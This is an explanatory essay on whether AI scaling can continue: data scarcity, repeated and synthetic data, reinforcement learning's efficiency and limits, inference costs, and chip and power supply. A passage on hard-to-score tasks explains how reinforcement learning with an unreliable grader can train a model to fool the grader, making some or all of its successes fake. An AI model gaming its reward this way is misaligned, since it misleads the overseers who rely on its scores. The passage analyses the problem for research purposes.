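In the Chinchilla formula, a developer who enlarges only the model leaves the error from limited data where it was, so each further increase buys less. The cheapest way to lower the error is to enlarge the model and the dataset together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute C is about 6 × N × D, and N is then D/20, the number of tokens needed is

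D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times the compute therefore calls for ten times the text.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI had used all of that for compute-efficient pretraining, it would have needed 41 trillion tokens to train a model with 2 trillion parameters.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Its central values are about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which together give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

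Much of that text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10% to 40% of it without a significant loss of performance, and that training on that portion several times multiplies its value by up to five. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4, a compute-efficient run would use up the stock on these dates:

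| Effective stock | Compute of the run that uses it up | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 | August 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 54 | early 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 600 | mid-2029 |

The stock of text is uncertain by a factor of ten, but this moves the date it runs out by less than three years. Villalobos and colleagues also give a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Text runs out sooner if developers train smaller models on more of it to make them cheaper to run. At five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, it runs out in 2027. Datasets have also grown faster than the formula requires, by 2.7 times a year according to *AI in 2030* and 3.7 times according to Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes. At the higher rate, a 41-trillion-token dataset would reach 300 trillion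 tokens in early 2027.

The forecast has changed once. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Demand grew roughly as the group expected, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, but the estimate of the stock was too low. Other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than books and scientific papers do, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expects that frontier runs could use all public human text before 2030, although it doesn't expect data as a whole to run out by then.

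Outsiders can't easily check how close developers are to running out of data, since OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the datasets used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Enlarging the stock of data would delay a shortage by less than one might expect. Doubling the data supports four times the compute, which is only ten months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. Tripling the data would delay the shortage by 16 months, and increasing it tenfold would delay it by just under three years.

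### Reading the same text again

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on between 1 and 16 passes over the same text and compared them with models that had read fresh text. They measure the average value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number the model trains on including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. If a model trains on 100 billion tokens four times and reaches the same loss as one trained once on 340 billion fresh tokens, its 300 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 240 billion fresh ones would have, so η is 240/300, or 0.8.

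A token in the second pass over the training data was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. These results roughly agree with the older rule that up to four passes are nearly as good as new data.

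Their results also show that repetition helps only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from training a model of 164 million parameters for 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, a larger model or more passes made the loss worse. When the amount of text stayed fixed, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. According to Chai and Xiong, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends fewer passes when compute is large. All these models are tiny by frontier standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

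Training on the same text more than once cannot postpone the 2028 date, because the figure of 300 trillion tokens already counts repeated text. If a quarter of the indexed web is good enough to train on, there are only about 130 trillion tokens of unique, usable text.

### Spending surplus compute on scarce text

A developer that has spare chips but no new text can train a larger model on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to about two tenfold increases in compute before progress levelled off. This estimate depends heavily on the scaling law used. The corrected Chinchilla constants give about two tenfold increases, but the constants published in 2022 give just under one.

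Changes to the training recipe may achieve more. In the 200-million-token experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million under the ordinary recipe, because large models memorise a small dataset instead of learning its general patterns. The remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With the best setting, 30 times the usual one, performance kept improving as models grew.

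Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more, probably because each model learns different useful features of the text. The researchers estimate that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43, while an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.27. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, but the researchers trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

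The fivefold saving in data reported earlier is in addition to the gain from repetition, since the method it improves on already trains on the same text many times. At frontier scale, the saving would delay a data shortage by about two years, but nobody has shown that it holds at that scale. The nearest thing to a practical test was further training on mathematical text, in which the method did better with 4 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion.

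### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

In a 2024 analysis of the limits on scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image and each second of video counts as 22 tokens, they add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the raw text of the indexed web. Audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion.

The number of tokens an image counts as is close to arbitrary. One model, Chameleon-34B, turns each image into 1,024 tokens. At that rate, the images alone would amount to 10 quadrillion tokens, but they wouldn't contain any more information. It matters more whether training on pictures improves a model's reasoning and writing, and Epoch AI found too little research to tell. In 2024, it guessed that images, video and audio could triple the data available. By 2025, it thought they might increase the stock tenfold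 or more, but only if training on them brought comparable gains in valuable abilities.

Private text is plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, enough to postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. But using private messages would violate people's privacy, much of the text is low quality, and rival companies own it. Developers can license better text, as OpenAI has from Stack Overflow and *The Atlantic*, but such deals add little to the total supply they can train on.

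Developers also cannot simply pay people to write more text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can already write on a similar scale. By early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text may make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model learns from the output of the one before, the text becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic, a process researchers call model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it.

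A calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose the first model estimates an average from 1,000 real measurements, and each later model estimates it only from 1,000 values generated by the model before it. Each generation adds a sampling error of the same size, so after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times the original.

If every model instead trains on all the earlier data, including the real measurements, the second batch makes up half of the total, the third makes up a third, and so on. Each new batch's error therefore counts for less, and the squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original. It reaches 1.55 times the original after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times.

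The second setup is more realistic because developers have no reason to throw away human text. Keeping that text prevents damage, but the error still never falls below its original value, because a model's own output contains no new information about the world. Synthetic data can improve a model only if it adds information from outside the model.

Models can generate useful training data when a program can check their answers. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one correct solution, which the program can identify and add to the training data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and that these led to trillions of generated tokens.

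An imperfect check works much less well. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If only 2% of all answers are correct, 71% of the accepted answers are wrong. Harder problems need more reliable checks, so this method is strongest in mathematics and programming, where checks are most reliable.

Developers can also have a model rewrite human text, which keeps facts the model could not have supplied itself. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) cites several recent projects of this kind, including one on "recycling" web text and one on synthetic data for pretraining runs of trillions of tokens.

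Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimates how much compute it takes to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses text generated by its current model to train a new one with ten times the compute. The current model has about a third as many parameters as the new one, and running it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Reasoning step by step multiplies that by ten and, Epoch assumes, makes the text as good as the output of a model with ten times the training compute. Generating the dataset then takes 2 × 10 / 3.16, or about 6.3, operations per token for each parameter of the new model, slightly more than the 6 needed to train it.

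Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute required. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about five months. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because nobody had successfully used the technique in pretraining frontier models. Generating data can also take much more compute than this. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train it.

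### Where data is a cost and where it is a limit

A shortage of new human text seems more likely to make progress in general pretraining more expensive than to stop it. A developer that runs out can combine larger models, better training methods, pictures and synthetic text, and only some of these have to work for progress to continue. A modest slowdown in pretraining around 2028 is plausible.

Funding also becomes tight at that point. Nesov's trend reaches a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, the amount of compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect public text to run out. But slower growth in compute also slows growth in the need for data, so the two limits do not simply add up. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, compute-efficient datasets would grow by 18% a year, and doubling the stock of data would delay a shortage by four years instead of ten months.

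The data that developers lack now is more specialised. *AI in 2030* predicts that the most valuable kinds will include hard problems whose solutions a program can check, and knowledge that the web covers poorly, such as less common programming languages. People publish finished reports and programs, but seldom a record of the months of failed attempts and decisions behind them. To learn long tasks, models need such records, or practice environments that imitate the work and score the result. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the leading companies spent far more on compute than on data. They expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. One of those colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu, has since left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a startup that builds virtual work environments and training data for AI developers.

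Collections of expert examples can be small, because developers can reuse them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model is trained on long written-out reasoning, making more passes over fewer examples can work better than adding examples. But each example gets more expensive as tasks get longer. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a record of a month's work costs $16,700 and a record of a year's work costs $200,000. Ten thousand year-long examples would cost $2 billion, which the largest developers could pay. Even if they hired ten thousand experts at once, the first complete record would take a year.

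If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the longest tasks models can do will get eight times as long each year, and so will the human work needed to produce each new training example. This would be less of a problem if models learned from less practice, as people do. Otherwise, developers will need practice environments that run faster than real life. They can build these for software, where a program runs in seconds, but a drug trial or a year of managing a company can be sped up only if someone can simulate it accurately.

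Some scientific fields face the same limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, depended on databases of structures that laboratories had already measured. *AI in 2030* predicts that similar tools for other molecules will need similar databases, and web text cannot replace them. In such fields, the pace of laboratory work and long projects could hold AI back even while general models keep improving.

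## How far reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can go

A shortage of human text matters less if models can improve through practice, as they do in reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a program can score. How much RL can improve models depends on how much they learn from each attempt and how much valuable work can be scored reliably.

### How a model learns from scored attempts

Many developers use a version of GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model receives a problem and writes a group of solutions, often 16. An automatic checker awards each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then works out how each attempt compares with the rest of the group:

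advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so the algorithm reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a sound argument.

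If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on the problems a model most needs to learn from. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16, and a model that solves it in 0.1% of attempts has a 1.6% chance.

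Problems that the model always solves are as useless for training as problems it never solves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) therefore ignore any group in which all attempts get the same score, and retire a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. So a developer needs a steady supply of problems that are hard for the current model but that it can sometimes solve.

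### Why long tasks teach so little per unit of compute

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Late in training, when the next token is fairly predictable, seeing it provides about 3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is.

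| | Tokens before the model gets feedback | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on competition mathematics | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on a task that takes a person 90 minutes | 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The last row relies on Ord's guess at how many tokens OpenAI's o3 model generated on such tasks. An attempt provides at most one bit on average, which requires a success rate of 50%. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

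If the number of tokens per task grows in proportion to task length, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the information per token falls eightfold each year, while training compute grows only four- to fivefold a year. A developer that always trained on tasks at the edge of its models' ability would get less feedback every year, unless RL took a growing share of its compute.

Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers. They are ceilings, and a model may learn far less than the ceiling in pretraining. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit. A bit about whether a plan worked is also more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. RL has greatly improved reasoning despite its low ceiling, so we can't predict from a count of bits when it will stop working.

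### Paying for accuracy with longer reasoning

RL also makes longer chains of thought more useful. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from Sonnet 3.6. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 scored only slightly higher. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement came from the extra tokens.

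On many reasoning tests, using 100 times as much inference compute raises a score from about 20% to about 80%. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about 30 percentage points. If an answer costs 10 cents at 20% accuracy, it costs $1 at 50% and $10 at 80%. On some tests the score levels off before 80%, however much compute is added.

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning with every question. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they came from, but could cost 30 times as much to use at full strength.

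### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

If RL only brings out what a pretrained model can already do, pretraining limits what RL can achieve, and slower progress in pretraining would eventually slow RL as well. Researchers test whether RL is limited in this way by giving a model many attempts at each problem.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt, called pass@1, rises from 5.5% to 40%. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. The base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%. The RL model's pass@256 is only 50%. Training has made the model far more useful, even though it can now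 solve fewer problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but that their base models solved more problems when given many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, however, did beat its base model even with many attempts.

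Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* is pessimistic about how far reinforcement learning can go. It cites a study in which base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both were given enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400. With further RL training, the base models needed fewer attempts to overtake. It also cites an experiment in which 1,000 worked examples brought ordinary models to about the level of RL-trained ones, which suggests that the ordinary models already had most of the ability.

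Longer training has given a different result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a small model on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). The training produced solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reproduced both outcomes. They trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave them up to 1,024 attempts per question. On mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a reasoning task the base model rarely solved, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

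They also sorted that model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

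Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen or narrow coverage by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 10%. If RL raises the success rate tenfold, that chance becomes 64%, so the problem looks newly solvable even though the model learned no new strategy.

The dispute matters less in practice than it sounds, because a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is useless to most people, and a model that finds it reliably is a real improvement. A harder limit is that RL cannot reward solutions that never appear during training. Cai and colleagues got past this by writing worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, with a teacher model's help, and then continuing with RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above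 the base models', while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so people would have to supply the missing ideas.

The published experiments show that reinforcement learning can fail to widen a model's abilities. But they used models of at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than frontier developers can afford, so they don't show that it must fail.

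### The S-curve of RL training

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL, and R(C) is the success rate after that training. R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. For the paper's best recipe, B is about 2. A run then achieves 90% of its gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M, after which further compute adds almost nothing to the success rate.

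The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. The researchers also found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling, although progress was slower at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the small one.

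A flattening curve therefore means that one model has little left to gain from training with one recipe on one set of problems. The developer can start a new curve by changing the model, the recipe or the problems. A stronger base model is one of the surest ways to raise the level that RL can reach, so developers still need larger pretraining runs.

The predictions are less reliable on other kinds of problem. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then trained for nearly twice as long. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while one that added programming problems flattened like the S-curve. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were poor. The two curves had often looked nearly the same over the range used for fitting, so a developer halfway through a run may not know whether the run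 is near its ceiling.

### Ord's argument that the first jump cannot be repeated

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute. Ord concludes that RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain, so it would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, fit this pattern.

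This was still worthwhile at first because RL used so little compute. The table shows how total training compute changes when RL compute grows tenfold at each step and pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
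| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as tripling the length of the model's reasoning. The first increase barely raises total training compute, while the last raises it almost tenfold. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row of the table. From there, RL compute can grow only slightly faster than total training compute. If the total grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, whereas OpenAI made the tenfold step from o1 to o3 within months.

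Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement between two generations of GPT models. For xAI, that would mean replacing each chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size. In November 2025, he expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL before it became too expensive, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results.

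Ord allowed for further jumps and more spending on inference, so the rapid benchmark gains of 2026 don't refute him. His estimate of the slope is the weaker part of his argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he read it from a few points on charts with no absolute numbers. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If better methods doubled the slope at the frontier, developers would need 100 times the RL compute for a gain that would take 10,000 times by Ord's estimate. They had little reason to look for such methods while RL was a tiny part of the budget.

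Epoch agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. It adds that RL has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's tasks.

### How long high running costs last

Epoch's other objection is that an expensive ability soon becomes cheap. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and newer models often reach an answer in fewer steps.

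That is at the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, which found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the fall for one science benchmark into factors of about 1.3 from hardware and 3.2 from algorithms (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), which multiply to 4.2. Competition between sellers probably explains some of the rest, but it can't keep lowering prices once profit margins are thin.

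Meanwhile, running the best models on these benchmarks has become 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. The price of a fixed level of ability can still fall over the same period. If an ability costs 100 times too much when it first appears, a price that falls 5- to 10-fold a year makes it affordable in two to three years, so high inference costs delay its use but don't prevent it.

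This depends on prices falling as fast for difficult work as for benchmarks. Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to act competently across many tasks. Genewein and colleagues write that more advanced systems might need much more compute per task, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to keep spending more.

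Running costs can also rise because the model is doing more work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates spending more on the same task from completing larger tasks. Redwood estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If half the attempts fail and each retry is independent, the cost per success is about 6% of what a person would cost, plus the cost of checking the work. Running costs could therefore rise a lot before they alone made a model more expensive than a person.

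### Tasks that are hard to score

Outside mathematics and programming, reliable checks are rarer. No program can determine whether a legal strategy or a research proposal is good, and a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail. Developers can pay people to grade such work, which is slow, or use another model, which may reward mistakes it would make itself.

An unreliable grader does more harm in training than in a test, because RL makes whatever earns a reward more common. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 3% of attempts and fools the grader in another 1%. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model of RL, training keeps the strategies that earn a reward in the same proportions as in the base model. The fully trained model would get a perfect score, but a quarter of its successes would be fake. This result depends on a small penalty for moving away from the base model. Without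 that penalty, training would settle entirely on whichever strategy was more common at the start, even if that strategy was fooling the grader.

Genewein and colleagues' "evaluation problem", the lack of a reliable way to score ability beyond human level, therefore affects training as well as measurement. If graders can't tell a good answer from a better one, they can't give the better one a higher reward, so RL has no signal for improving the model.

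The problem is much smaller where answers can be checked formally. A program can verify each step of a proof written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, even if no person follows the argument. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many in this form. RL could therefore make models far better than people at mathematics, as it did with Go, while progress in law or management would have to wait for better graders.

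### Transfer from mathematics and code to other work

Developers would have less need to score such work if skills from mathematics and programming carried over to it, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different families on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made one of them better at programming, but not at everything.

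They attribute this to RL strengthening strategies that worked on the training problems. Performance on another task improves if the task needs the same strategies and falls if it needs ones that training has suppressed. Transfer also depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that when each training step used few problems, models kept improving on problems like those they had practised but stalled early on other benchmarks. Larger batches avoided this early stall.

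Ord suspects that weak transfer results from how little information RL provides. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen to teach, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities their developers hadn't anticipated. RL has tended to produce specialists. When DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, teaching it another usually became harder. Ord expects fewer unanticipated abilities as developers rely more on RL, and thinks that progress on the benchmarks they target will be a weaker indicator of progress on other tasks.

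Language models start with much broader knowledge than those game-playing systems, and developers now apply RL to many more fields. But if transfer stays this uneven, the fields with the slowest or least reliable feedback will improve last, even if developers have all the chips they want.

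## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and synthetic data make up for scarce human text by using more computing, so they depend on a growing supply of chips and electricity. In its 2024 analysis of the limits on scaling, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. From there, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year to reach Epoch's figure by the end of 2030, or nearly fourfold a year to reach it by the start of 2030.

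### How Epoch AI calculated the physical limits

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the run required 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

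27 MW × 5,000 / 24 = 5,600 MW

That is about 6 gigawatts (GW). Aluminium smelters, among the hungriest industrial sites, need about 1 GW.

For the supply side, Epoch estimated the capacity of US data centres at 40 GW and expected it to reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 GW. That is only slightly more than the run needs, and the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 2 to 45 GW.

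A run of this size also needs almost 20 million H100s, or newer chips with the same total computing power. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must be about 100 million H100s or the equivalent. Epoch's median projection was several times higher. Epoch expected the bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. It was less concerned about processor production, because Nvidia's 2024 output of H100s needed only about 5% of the suitable capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

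Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because some steps have to happen in order. Training updates the model's weights after each batch of text. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the layers one at a time, forwards and then backwards, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Epoch estimated the resulting delay on a very large cluster at about 400 microseconds per layer.

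Delays would be tolerable in a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, though they would matter for much larger runs. A compute-efficient run of that size would use about 820 trillion tokens, or 14 million batches of 60 million tokens. In a model with 1,000 layers, the delays would total 0.4 seconds per batch, or about two months over the whole run. Spreading the work across distant US sites would add about 0.11 seconds per batch, or 17 days in total, provided the links could carry enough data.

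| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Communication delays | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch concluded that power would bind first and chips second. It considered the supply of training data the most uncertain limit.

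### Chip supply since 2024

Chip supply is on course to pass what the run requires well before 2030. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled in a year, so chipmakers sold about 13 million of them in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. If annual sales instead stayed at their 2026 level, it would pass 100 million in mid-2028.

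But growth of 2.5-fold a year is slower than the four- to fivefold growth of frontier training runs, and much slower than the sixfold growth in new capacity in 2023. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the bottlenecks Epoch had identified, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory makers had achieved much of their earlier growth by converting production lines for ordinary memory, and each line can be converted only once. In 2024, one analyst firm expected output of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. If chips also became 44% faster each year without needing more memory per chip, total computing power could grow 2.1-fold a year. To keep up 2.5-fold growth, memory makers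 would therefore have to beat that forecast.

Shortages also raise prices, so higher spending doesn't buy proportionally more computing. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Meta increased its 2026 budget in April partly because component prices were rising. By May, renting an AI chip cost about 30% more per hour than at the start of the year.

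Measuring only how much arithmetic chips can do may understate recent gains. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and both have improved.

### Larger sites and the electricity to run them

In September 2024, the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 1, with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with the capacity of 760,000. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity was doubling every seven months. The record for electrical power doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly than computing capacity by about as much as leading chips improve in energy efficiency, roughly 40% a year.

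Meta's Hyperion is the largest site on Epoch's list of plans, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That is 3.4 times the capacity planned for xAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026, which implies that the largest site's capacity will double every ten months instead of seven. Developers may still announce a bigger site. Even at the slower pace, the largest site would reach 20 million H100-equivalents around January 2030, the number needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

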